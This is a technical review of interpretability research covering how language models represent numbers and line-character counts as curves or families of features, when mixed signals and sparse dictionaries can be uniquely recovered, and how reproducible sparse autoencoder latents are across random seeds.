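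Each of Llama's neurons also multiplies two readings of its input. On calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one number from each reading, a natural way to form the products a Clock needs. On ordinary addition, both readings mix both numbers, so it remains unclear whether Llama uses a Clock or a Pizza.

Feucht and colleagues could steer the model's answers by moving the circles to a new sum, but they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. For this reason, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the team's summary, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". Their threshold for selecting neurons may also have missed some with long periods, since the errors that remain when only the 28 selected neurons are active occur mostly when both numbers are large.

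## Character counts as a curve or as a family of features

The arithmetic prompts contained the numbers that the models had to represent, but a language model sometimes needs a number that appears nowhere in its input, such as the length of the current line. Old emails, source code and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a line break when the next word wouldn't fit. But the model receives tokens, not characters, and its input doesn't include the length of each token or the width of the lines.

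*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, breaking lines only between words. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks reliably by the third line. In their main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", takes up ten characters with its space and full stop, so it won't fit and the model should predict a line break.

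### From token lengths to a line break

Haiku first estimates how many characters the line has so far. Each token's embedding reflects the token's length, and attention heads in the first layer combine these lengths. At the start of a line, each head attends to the last line break, then shifts its attention to recent tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so a head that switches after four tokens and then looks back over four more would push the estimate towards 16 characters before the switch and towards 32 once the break is out of its range. The head also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

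Different heads change their output at different character counts. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Each first-layer head moves the activations along a nearly straight line, but the sum of their outputs follows a curve. Suppose one head's output changes only between 0 and 40 characters and another's only between 40 and 80. If the two heads write in different directions, the sum moves in the first head's direction up to 40 characters and in the second head's direction from 40 to 80.

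To see the whole curve, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance of these averages, and in the first three the curve resembles a helix, like the one for integers. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which is compatible with either a line or a helix, because a helix also advances steadily in one direction. The represented count is somewhat imprecise, as probes trained to identify the exact count had a typical error of about five characters.

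The model then has to compare the count with the line width, which it represents on the line-break tokens. An attention head computes one vector from the current token and one from each earlier token, and attends most where their inner product is largest. Certain heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, rotate the curve for the count relative to the curve for the width. On a single circle, with count i, width k and a rotation equivalent to ε characters, the inner product would be

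cos(ω(i + ε)) cos(ωk) + sin(ω(i + ε)) sin(ωk) = cos(ω(i + ε − k))

where ω is the angle per character. This is largest when k − i = ε, so the head responds when ε characters remain, whatever the width. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the inner product would be proportional to i × k, which just grows with both.

One boundary head isn't enough, because it can respond the same way to different distances. The first head that Gurnee and colleagues examined did not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Haiku uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, and their summed output traces a curve representing the number of characters remaining. Two dimensions account for 92% of the curve's variance.

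Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token lie in almost perpendicular subspaces. This makes the decision simple, because with one quantity on each axis, a straight line can separate the cases where the next word fits from those where it doesn't. The researchers placed such a boundary using averaged activations and tested it on real text. Its AUC was 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time it ranks a random place that needs a line break above a random place that doesn't. Some of the errors arise because Haiku's prediction of the next word is uncertain.

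### Changing the count

Removing the six-dimensional subspace for the character count substantially raised the loss only when the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the averages for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. The two-dimensional subspace for the number of characters remaining also passed both kinds of test.

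A further experiment tested a prediction about new inputs. The researchers noticed that some heads that normally attend to the previous line break switch to the string @@ in listings of code changes. When they inserted @@ into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it, and the insertion disrupted the prediction of a line break. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most moderately changed the probability of a break, originally 0.79, and most of those with a large effect were related to code. Strings that drew more attention away from the line breaks tended to affect the prediction more. Because the researchers chose @@ from what they knew about the heads, this test is closer to what Shi and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness than a good fit would be.

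Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width, or how it handles a next word that spans several tokens.

### Ten latents or one curve

The researchers found the family of features before the curve. They first tried probes but made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They then used a crosscoder with 10 million latents and found ten whose activation depends smoothly on the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges are wider at higher counts, and for most counts two of the ten latents are active.

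Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from these ten latents alone. The resulting averages lie close to the original curve, with slight kinks near the atoms, but the paper gives no percentage to compare with the 95% for six principal components. They regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same object, with the count given either by ten activations, most of them zero, or by a position on the curve.

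The curve is the shorter description per token. Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula, with 7 bits per value and ten latents to choose from, gives about 21 bits for two active latents. The curve needs about 14 bits, about 7 to specify one of 150 positions and another 7 for the strength of the signal. If each label has to specify a latent from all 10 million, the two latents need about 60 bits. That comparison is a little unfair, since the crosscoder also describes everything else in the text.

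The curve also takes fewer numbers to define. If the activations had 4,096 entries, as in GPT-J, six directions and six coordinates for each of the 150 counts would take about 25,500 numbers, compared with about 82,000 for ten atoms and the ten encoder directions that detect them. Waves could replace the table of coordinates, but the fit would be somewhat worse. Gurnee and colleagues found that waves explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components. Waves do worse because they repeat at regular intervals, while the latents' ranges widen.

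The curve lets us describe a boundary head's operation as one rotation, whereas describing it with latents takes a separate table for each head, showing how strongly each latent for the count interacts with each latent for the width. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra detail a "complexity tax". But researchers must realise that the model counts characters before they can draw the curve, since the first step is to average over tokens with the same count. The crosscoder found the latents without the researchers specifying what to look for. The researchers had no curve for the part of the computation that predicts the next word and relied on latents alone.

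It is not obvious that ten is the right number of pieces. Crosscoders of different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges, so Gurnee and colleagues call the division canonical in some sense. They suggest that the start of the line, where the count is zero, anchors it. A closed circle would have no anchor, so one could rotate all the ranges together without making the description worse. The agreement between crosscoders is evidence that the training method settles on one division, but not that Haiku computes with those pieces. The division is also not completely clean, because three of the latents cover roughly the same range, 20 to 45 characters, and differ in how they respond to the line width.

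In another model, the features may correspond to individual neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the output of a layer of neurons from its input. They found eight latents in layer 20 of Google's Gemma 3 4B that each peak clearly at some position in the line. Seven of these each follow the response of a single neuron, and in most of those cases the latent's weights also match the neuron's. A family of neurons is therefore a third description of the count, and it needs no dictionary. This may not apply to Haiku, where attention heads build the count in the first two layers. A transcoder is also more likely than a crosscoder to find latents that match neurons, because it is trained to reproduce the neurons' output.

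### Waves without a mechanism for waves

The helix invites a comparison with the trigonometric algorithms for addition, but principal components can turn into waves even when nothing in the network computes one. Take six values arranged in a ring and six neurons, also in a ring. Each value activates its own neuron and the next one, both with strength 0.71. These are simple detectors with overlapping ranges. Each value's activation vector has an inner product of 1 with itself, ½ with each neighbour's and 0 with the rest:

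```
1  ½  0  0  0  ½
½  1  ½  0  0  0
0  ½  1  ½  0  0
0  0  ½  1  ½  0
0  0  0  ½  1  ½
½  0  0  0  ½  1
```

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, which makes the matrix circulant. The positions of the six values along a principal component form an eigenvector of this matrix, meaning a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales. (Subtracting the average first removes the constant eigenvector.) Now multiply the matrix by a wave, v_j = cos(60°·kj). Entry j becomes

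v_j + ½(v_{j−1} + v_{j+1}) = (1 + cos(60°·k)) v_j

so the wave keeps its shape. The same holds for sines. The factor is 1.5 for k = 1, 0.5 for k = 2 and 0 for k = 3. The first two principal components are therefore a cosine and a sine that go round once, and together they hold 75% of the variance. The next two go round twice and hold the rest.

A different rule for how similarity falls with distance would change these factors, but the components would still be waves. Gurnee and colleagues use this argument to explain a pattern they call ringing. As two counts move apart, the similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then rises again. This happens when a narrow peak of similarity is represented in only a few dimensions, because only the largest waves are kept. They also produced ringing in a simulation without a language model, in which 100 points in six dimensions attracted their neighbours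 and repelled the others.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains where such similarities might come from. Simple models such as word2vec give each word a vector based on which words occur near it. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that if this frequency depends only on that distance, the principal components of the months' vectors are waves. Slow waves usually have the largest amplitudes, so the months form a circle in the first two components. The prediction matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and a language model's internal activations well.

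A scale with two ends, such as historical years, needs a separate calculation because its similarity matrix is not circulant. Karkada and colleagues solve the case where similarity falls as exp(−distance/σ). For positions from −1 to 1 and σ = 1, the frequency of the first component satisfies k + arctan k = π, so k is about 2.03. That wave completes about 65% of a cycle over the range, and the second completes about 105%. Plotting the two against each other gives an open loop, and the faster waves add ripples in further dimensions.

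The months still formed a circle even when the researchers deleted all the statistics on pairs of months. Other words carry the same information: "ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August". The proofs cover only word vectors, though, and a character count is not a word but a quantity Haiku has to calculate. Still, a blurred count would also make neighbouring values look alike, so the same argument may well apply.

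Finding waves in the principal components is thus weak evidence about how a model computes. The better evidence for rotation in Haiku comes from the weights of the boundary heads and from the interventions. Waves do make the rotation possible, because a single matrix can move every count forward by the same amount along a cosine and sine of the same frequency. Most tightly coiled curves have no such matrix.

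### The count in open models

Outside researchers cannot check Haiku's weights, but they can look for the same curve in models with public weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports results for several model families on text with lines of up to 150 characters. Accuracy here is the share of expected line breaks that a model predicts, so it doesn't penalise breaks in the wrong place.

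| Model | Accuracy | Best layer for a linear probe | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (four sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

All of these models except GPT-2 have a clear curve, but the probes work best in later layers than they do in Haiku. Size doesn't explain the differences in accuracy, since Pythia-410m does far better than the largest GPT-2. T-Tech suspects that the training data matters more. Models with similar geometry can also differ in ability. The count is about equally easy to read from both Pythia models, but the smaller one predicts far fewer line breaks.

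Three components are enough in these models, whereas Haiku's curve needed six. Some of the difference could come from the data, because the open models' text had a single line width, while Gurnee and colleagues mixed lines of many widths. In the mixed data, the average for 140 characters comes only from wide lines, while the average for 10 comes from all lines. If Haiku's activations also vary with line width, this mixing would add dimensions to the averaged curve.

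T-Tech also reports that the curve turns anticlockwise in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B but clockwise in Gemma-2-9B. This difference doesn't matter, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and flipping one reverses the direction. The fitted period is about 155 characters in all three models, but the sampled range may explain this. The slowest waves complete roughly one cycle over whatever range the researcher samples, which here was 150 characters. Wrapping the text at 100 characters would show whether the period comes from the model or the data.

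T-Tech found a similar result for latents in Llama and Gemma-2. It projected the averages onto the subspace spanned by the autoencoder latents most sensitive to position, and the projection preserved most of the curve. This is an easier test than the one on Haiku, because a projection uses the best-fitting weight for each latent's direction instead of the latent's own activation.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the curve. In layer 5, three principal components capture 96.8% of the variance of the averages for each character count, close to T-Tech's 97.1%. Removing these components sharply increased errors in placing line breaks, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. An ideal helix, with a steady rise and a single wave, captured only 69% of the variance when the team fitted it to individual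 tokens. This is a harder test because tokens with the same count scatter around their average and an ideal helix is much less flexible than three principal components.

On lines of up to 300 characters, Llama missed the correct place for a break by 13.5 characters on average. Todd and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights to move the layer-5 activations closer to the ideal helix, without training the model on where to break lines. The average error fell to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. But when they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Copying other directions, or activations from later layers, recovered much of the improvement. Training towards the helix had therefore also changed the activations outside its three dimensions, and most of the improvement came from those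 changes.

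## Recovering hidden sources from mixed signals

In the cases so far, researchers knew which variable they were looking for. They could count characters themselves, so they could average a model's activations over every token at character 42. For most features, nobody has a list of true values, so researchers have to infer both the features and their directions from the activations alone. Statisticians call this problem separating mixed signals. The usual example is a room where several people talk at once and several microphones each record a different mix of the voices.

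In the simplest version there are as many recordings as voices, and

x = As

where s lists the values of the n sources at one moment, x lists the n recordings, and A is an invertible matrix of mixing weights. We observe only x. As with the rival dictionaries in the first section, any invertible matrix M gives an equal fit, here with the sources Ms mixed by AM⁻¹. Only an assumption about the sources can reduce this ambiguity.

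### From any matrix to a rotation

Suppose the sources are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. (We can fix the variance because the scale of a source is arbitrary.) The covariance matrix of the recordings is then AAᵀ, which we can estimate from the data. Whitening multiplies x by the inverse square root of this matrix, which makes the recordings uncorrelated with variance 1. The whitened recordings equal Qs for some matrix Q. Their covariance, QQᵀ, is the identity, so Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

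After whitening, the sources are still mixed by an unknown rotation. The rotation has one angle for two sources and 768 × 767/2 = 294,528 angles for 768 sources, the width of a GPT-2 layer. Principal components can't determine these angles because whitened data has the same variance in every direction.

If the sources are independent and Gaussian, the data cannot determine the rotation. The sources' joint density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + … + s_n²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation leaves that distance unchanged, so every angle gives the same distribution of data.

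The angle can be recovered for other distributions. For example, if two independent sources are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, the data lie at the four corners of a square. Rotating the data by 45 degrees moves the corners to (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). The new coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because one is zero exactly when the other is not, so requiring independence rules out this rotation.

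Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the rotation that makes the components as independent as possible. One way to find it uses excess kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of y⁴ minus 3, and is zero for a Gaussian. If κ₁ and κ₂ are the values for the two sources, a component at angle θ has excess kurtosis

κ₁ cos⁴θ + κ₂ sin⁴θ

For the ±1 sources, κ₁ and κ₂ are both −2, and the sum runs from −2 along either source to −1 halfway between them, so it is farthest from zero only at the true sources. If the second source is Gaussian, κ₂ is 0. The sum is then farthest from zero along the first source, and the Gaussian source is perpendicular to it. If both are Gaussian, the sum is zero at every angle. In 1994, Pierre Comon proved the general result that the data determine independent sources up to order, sign and scale if at most one is Gaussian. His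 theorem also covers non-Gaussian sources whose excess kurtosis is zero.

The theorem would apply to a language model only if its features were independent and a layer had no more features than dimensions. Neither condition is likely to hold. A text in French is more likely than other texts to mention Paris, so the features for French and Paris are not independent, and superposition means that features outnumber dimensions.

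### Nonlinear mixing

The theorem also requires linear mixing. If x = f(s), where f can be any invertible function, independence no longer determines the sources. Take two independent sources, each uniform between 0 and 1. Convert each to a standard normal variable by matching percentiles, so that 0.84 becomes 1.0 and 0.50 becomes 0. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, which keeps independent standard normal variables independent, and convert back. The point (0.84, 0.50) passes through (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) and ends at (0.76, 0.76). The new sources are independent and uniform, like the old ones, but each depends on both of the originals. Every step is reversible, so a different invertible function turns the new sources into the same recordings.

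Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that such alternatives always exist. Locatello and colleagues made a similar argument in 2019 against methods meant to discover independent factors in unlabeled images.

Extra information can restore uniqueness. If the sources vary over time in characteristic ways, the order of the recordings can help. Choosing the inputs also helps. Shi and colleagues describe a result for functions that are sums of terms, each of which depends on the input along one direction. Under certain conditions, someone who can query such a function at any point can recover the directions, even if there are more directions than dimensions.

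Labels are a third kind of information, and language models have plenty of them, because the next token is a label. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, suppose that hidden variables z determine both the input, through an unknown invertible function, and the probability of each label y, which is proportional to exp(w_y·z). A network computes activations h from the input and gives label y a probability proportional to exp(u_y·h). If the network predicts the true probabilities exactly, then for any two labels y and y′

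(u_y − u_y′)·h = (w_y − w_y′)·z

because the constants of proportionality cancel. Each pair of labels gives one linear equation between h and z. Together they force h to equal Az for some matrix A, plus a part that has no effect on the predictions. The nonlinear function has dropped out.

The network needs at least as many dimensions as there are independent equations. Zhou and Klindt prove that in a narrower network the best encoding is generally nonlinear. In simulations that required eight dimensions, nonlinear encoders outperformed linear ones at widths of 2, 4 and 6, and both predicted almost perfectly at widths of 8 or more.

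In a language model, this result applies only to the activations that the final readout uses, whereas most of the cases in this report concern earlier layers. It also requires that the model's predictions be exact and that the true log-odds of the next token depend linearly on no more variables than the layer has dimensions. Even then, we still have to recover s from x = As without knowing A.

Zhou and Klindt also give conditions under which each neuron represents a single variable. There must be exactly as many neurons as variables, both must be non-negative, each variable must be exponentially distributed within every label, and training must find the solution with the least energy (the average squared activation) for a given variance within labels. The last condition matters because if a neuron computes *as* + *bt* from two non-negative variables *s* and *t*, its squared activation contains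 the term 2*abst*, which adds energy unless *a* or *b* is zero.

In simulations with five variables, only three of ten networks came close to this solution within a million training steps. All ten did when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. When they flipped the variables' signs at random half the time, the average correlation between neurons and variables fell from 0.99 to 0.05. The theorem may explain why some neurons are so selective, but it is little help in explaining layers with more features than neurons.

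### More sources than dimensions

When A has more columns than rows, even a known A doesn't determine s. For example, merging the two rival dictionaries for a two-neuron layer gives one dictionary with the atoms e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1) and (e₁ + e₂)/√2. The point (1, 1) then has one code that uses e₁ and e₂, and another that uses only the diagonal atom. Infinitely many codes between these two use all three atoms.

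Sparsity can make a code unique, depending on the spark of the dictionary A, which is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds 2k, each x has at most one code with k or fewer active atoms. To see why, suppose two different codes s and s′, each with at most k active atoms, give the same x. Then A(s − s′) = 0, and s − s′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so some 2k or fewer atoms are linearly dependent and the spark is at most 2k.

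In the example, any two atoms are linearly independent but all three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. A code with k atoms is guaranteed to be unique when the spark is greater than 2k, so codes with one atom are unique (3 > 2) but codes with two atoms may not be (3 < 4).

Sparsity makes the answer unique but not necessarily right. Say e₁ stands for "animal" and e₂ for whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals. A text about a dog then produces (1, 1). An SAE's sparsity penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for the true code but only 1.41 for the diagonal atom, so training will favor an atom for "dog and animal" and switch the animal atom off whenever the animal is a dog. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves more generally that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another one is. If a network stores features in such a hierarchy,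 sparse dictionary learning will not recover them, regardless of the amount of data.

Random atoms in 768 dimensions almost certainly have a spark of 769, which would make codes with up to 384 active atoms unique. But a trained dictionary is not random, and computing its spark is infeasible at this size, so researchers often use the coherence μ instead, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two atoms. If p atoms are dependent, the other p − 1 must cancel the one with the largest weight, and each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it. So (p − 1)μ is at least 1, the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, and codes with up to k active atoms are unique if μ(2k − 1) < 1. The weaker condition μ(k − 1) < 1, given in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025), does not guarantee uniqueness. The three atoms above meet it for k = 2, since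 μ is 0.71, but (1, 1) has two codes.

Coherence is too weak to give a guarantee for an SAE of realistic size. The GPT-2 dictionary from the first section has 25,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, so the Welch bound puts its coherence μ at 0.0355 or more. At that value, the guarantee covers at most 14 active atoms, but the SAE uses about 65. A stronger property called restricted isometry can cover more. According to Shi and colleagues, suitable random dictionaries have this property if the number of dimensions is at least a constant times k log(D/k), where D is the number of atoms and k is the number of active atoms. For this SAE, that is about 390 times the constant, so a guarantee for 65 active atoms may be possible. However, nobody has shown that the trained dictionary has the property.

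### Unique codes and unique dictionaries

All of this assumes that the dictionary is known. For a network's activations, researchers also have to learn the dictionary, and whether they can recover it depends on the data as well as on the spark. If two features always occur together, the data determine only the plane that their atoms span, and any two different directions in that plane fit equally well.

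Hillar and Sommer gave sufficient conditions for uniqueness in 2015. The spark must exceed 2k, and the data must contain enough samples, in general position, from every combination of k atoms. A small case shows why these conditions work. Take five atoms in four dimensions with spark 5, and let every sample use two of them, which allows ten pairs. Collect 20 samples from each pair, with no two of the 200 along the same line. Now suppose that a second dictionary of five atoms can also represent every sample using at most two of its atoms.

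The 20 samples from one true pair all lie in a plane. The rival dictionary has only ten pairs, so at least two of these samples must use the same rival pair. Two samples in different directions determine a plane, so that rival pair spans the true plane. The same holds for all ten true planes, so they match the ten rival planes one to one. Each rival atom lies in several rival planes, and therefore where several true planes meet. Because the spark exceeds 4, two true planes meet only if they share a true atom, and then only along that atom. Every rival atom is therefore a true atom, up to sign and scale.

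Wang and colleagues state a theorem that the spark condition alone makes the dictionary unique, with no condition on the samples. This can't be right as stated, because if the data consisted of one sample, an atom pointing in its direction would fit it perfectly, whatever the true atoms were.

In general, Hillar and Sommer's condition requires k times the square of the number of combinations in samples. For 65 atoms out of 25,000, there are about 10¹⁹⁵ combinations, so no dataset could meet it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so far less data may determine the dictionary in practice, though this theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also assumes that the atoms reproduce every sample exactly, whereas the GPT-2 SAE leaves 7% of the variance unexplained.

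Wang and colleagues tested a case with less data. They generated 100,000 samples from 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time, so there were far fewer samples than the 75 million possible combinations of five atoms. After matching learned atoms to true ones, they found an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 for an ordinary SAE and 0.81 for a variant that trains the latents in a fixed order. The samples evidently contained more information about the true atoms than the ordinary SAE extracted.

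The same distinction limits the part of "Complete or Sparse" that concerns SAEs. Zhou and Klindt suppose that at most k of the variables z are active at once, and that the labels depend on z only through the measurements A*z, which are fewer than the variables. They also suppose that A* has a spark above 2k. They prove that the trained network's matrix A sends the same vectors to zero as A*. A therefore has the same spark, so z is the unique sparse solution of Az = h, where h now means only the part of the activations that affects the predictions.

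The abstract says that this enables dictionary learning "to perfectly recover individual latents". But the theorem assumes that we know A, and we don't know A if we have only the activations.

Their experiment covers both situations, with 16 variables compressed into eight dimensions. Given A, a standard sparse solver recovered the variables almost perfectly with one, two or three active at a time. With a dictionary learned from the activations, the correlation with the true variables was about 0.86 with one active variable and clearly lower with more. When only one variable is active, every activation vector is a positive multiple of one of the dictionary's 16 atoms, so the atoms can be read directly off the data. The learning procedure must therefore have missed them in that case, since the shortfall can't come from a lack of uniqueness.

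Zhou and Klindt also looked for signs of recovery in real networks. If two networks have recovered the same variables, neurons that are easy to interpret in one should have close counterparts in the other. This held for all twelve comparisons among four vision models, and more weakly for language models. For neurons recorded in two macaques, the correlations were positive but not statistically significant. The theory predicts this pattern, but it could also arise if simple, common properties are both easy to interpret and widely learned.

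### What is proved about sparse autoencoders

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines when an SAE, as opposed to an ideal dictionary learner, finds the true features. The SAE it analyses has no biases, no sparsity penalty, and a decoder that is the transpose of its encoder. Each feature is zero with probability S, independently of the others. The paper proves that as S approaches 1, the true feature directions become the unique optimum, up to order, if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features and no two feature directions have a positive inner product.

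These conditions suffice because features that are rare enough appear at most one at a time. The latent for the feature that is present has the correct value, and every other latent receives zero or a negative number, which the ReLU sets to zero.

For a language model, all three conditions are doubtful:

- Each latent in the GPT-2 SAE is inactive on about 99.7% of tokens, which sounds extremely sparse. But with 25,000 latents, about 65 are still active at once, and the proof needs at most one.
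- In a space of m dimensions, no more than 2m directions can avoid positive inner products with one another. With 768 dimensions the theorem can cover at most 1,536 features. The paper's own simulation has 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40, so its finding that latents respond to fewer features as S rises supports the trend more than the theorem.
- Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so nobody can choose the same number of latents.

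A single extra latent is enough to destroy uniqueness. Let two non-negative features lie along e₁ and e₂, and give the SAE three latents with directions (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. For an activation (a, b) with a at least as large as b, the latents are (a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2 and 0. Multiplying each by its direction and adding gives

½(a + b)(1, 1) + ½(a − b)(1, −1) = (a, b)

If b is larger, the third latent replaces the second in the same way. The SAE reconstructs every input perfectly, but none of its latents points along a feature. It does this by using two latents when only one feature is present. An SAE limited to one active latent could not do this, and a sparsity penalty would discourage it.

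Cui and colleagues also give examples of what goes wrong when features are less sparse. In one, three feature directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, with values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The three directions sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every value leaves the activation unchanged. The values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 therefore produce the same activation, and no decoder could tell the two cases apart. Only part of the error comes from the SAE, and the rest comes from information lost in the mixing.

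Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cover a wider family of methods that includes transcoders and crosscoders. They replace the training loss with a sum over features that occur one at a time, and show that this sum can be zero even when no latent matches a true feature. They also find many places where training may stall. In their smallest example, one latent responds to two features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while a second latent never activates. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't help, but changing both together might, so training isn't necessarily trapped there.

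The approximation is useful only if features are rarely active together. Its error is at most C(n(1 − S))², where n(1 − S) is the average number of active features and C is the largest squared error on any input. With an average of 65 active features, this bound is 4,225C, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed C. The bound is also uninformative for the paper's own benchmark, where 1,000 features are each active 1% of the time, giving a bound of 100C.

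The benchmark is still informative because its true directions are known. Tang and colleagues placed the 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs with 16,000 latents. A top-k SAE found 84.9% of the true directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A ReLU SAE with a sparsity penalty found none. Its best match for each true direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.21, compared with about 0.15 expected from 16,000 random directions. Since the features were the same, the difference must come from how the SAEs were built and trained.

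When the team pulled some of the top-k SAE's latents towards known feature directions, the share of the remaining features that the SAE recovered rose to 87.6%. To do this for a language model, researchers would first need some feature directions they already trusted. This benchmark is also an easy case, with 1.3 features per dimension, compared with 33 latents per dimension in the GPT-2 dictionary.

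## Sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds

Nobody has a list of true directions for a language model like the one Tang and colleagues had for their artificial data. Researchers can instead train the same SAE twice, changing only the random seed that sets its initial weights, and compare the latents. Both runs should find the same latents if the activations and the training method determine the features.

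*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) compares SAEs trained from different random seeds on several language models. The SAEs saw the same text in the same order. In the largest test, each SAE had about 131,000 latents and described a layer of neurons in Llama 3 8B. The two runs shared only 30% of their latents.

### Matching the latents

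The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 30,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose pair each latent in one SAE with exactly one latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. Taking the most similar pair first can miss the best overall pairing. Suppose A₁ has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with B₁ and 0.8 with B₂, while A₂ has 0.8 with B₁ and 0.1 with B₂. Pairing A₁ with B₁ leaves A₂ with B₂, for a total of 1.0, whereas the other pairing gives 1.6. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best overall pairing, but can take a lot of time and memory. Paulo and Belrose's research group, EleutherAI, reported in an earlier blog post that matching 131,000 latents took eight hours and over 300 GB of memory.

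Paulo and Belrose match latents across seeds twice, once by their atoms and once by their encoder directions. A latent counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. They chose this threshold because it excludes over 99% of the latents whose two matchings disagree. A cosine of 0.7 is far above the 0.15 or so expected by chance, but it is an angle of about 46 degrees, so shared latents can still differ noticeably. Using each latent's nearest neighbour instead of a one-to-one matching hardly changed the result.

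### What changes the overlap

Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the much smaller model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. EleutherAI's post had reported 53% for SAEs of the same size on the same layer, with the same threshold, so training details presumably matter too.

The overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose gave the SAE more latents or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs that use a ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more between runs than top-k SAEs. Earlier studies had found more than 90% overlap on GPT-2, but with ReLU SAEs that had fewer latents.

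Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained from different random seeds and found that about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend better than one that falls to zero.

Training on more data makes SAE latents more reproducible, but only up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matched latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller amounts, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the latents have stabilized. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues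 (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs for GPT-2 on up to 10 billion tokens. The share of latents that almost never reappeared in other runs fell at first but levelled off at about 8%.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will eventually match one trained on all of it. But they assume that every optimal SAE has the same features, apart from their order, and that training finds an optimum, so the proof can't establish whether the features are unique.

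### Are the unshared latents meaningful?

Paulo and Belrose tested whether unshared latents are just noise. They had a language model describe each latent from 40 examples, then use the description to decide which of 200 passages activated the latent. Half of the passages did. Latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well.

One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its contrast, so it shows that such latents exist but doesn't show that they are typical. Still, a single run probably misses some interpretable latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a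 useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

SAEs can also learn similar latents because they started from the same seed. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection. Other researchers had matched latents between neighbouring layers in that collection, and some of those matches may be due to the shared seed.

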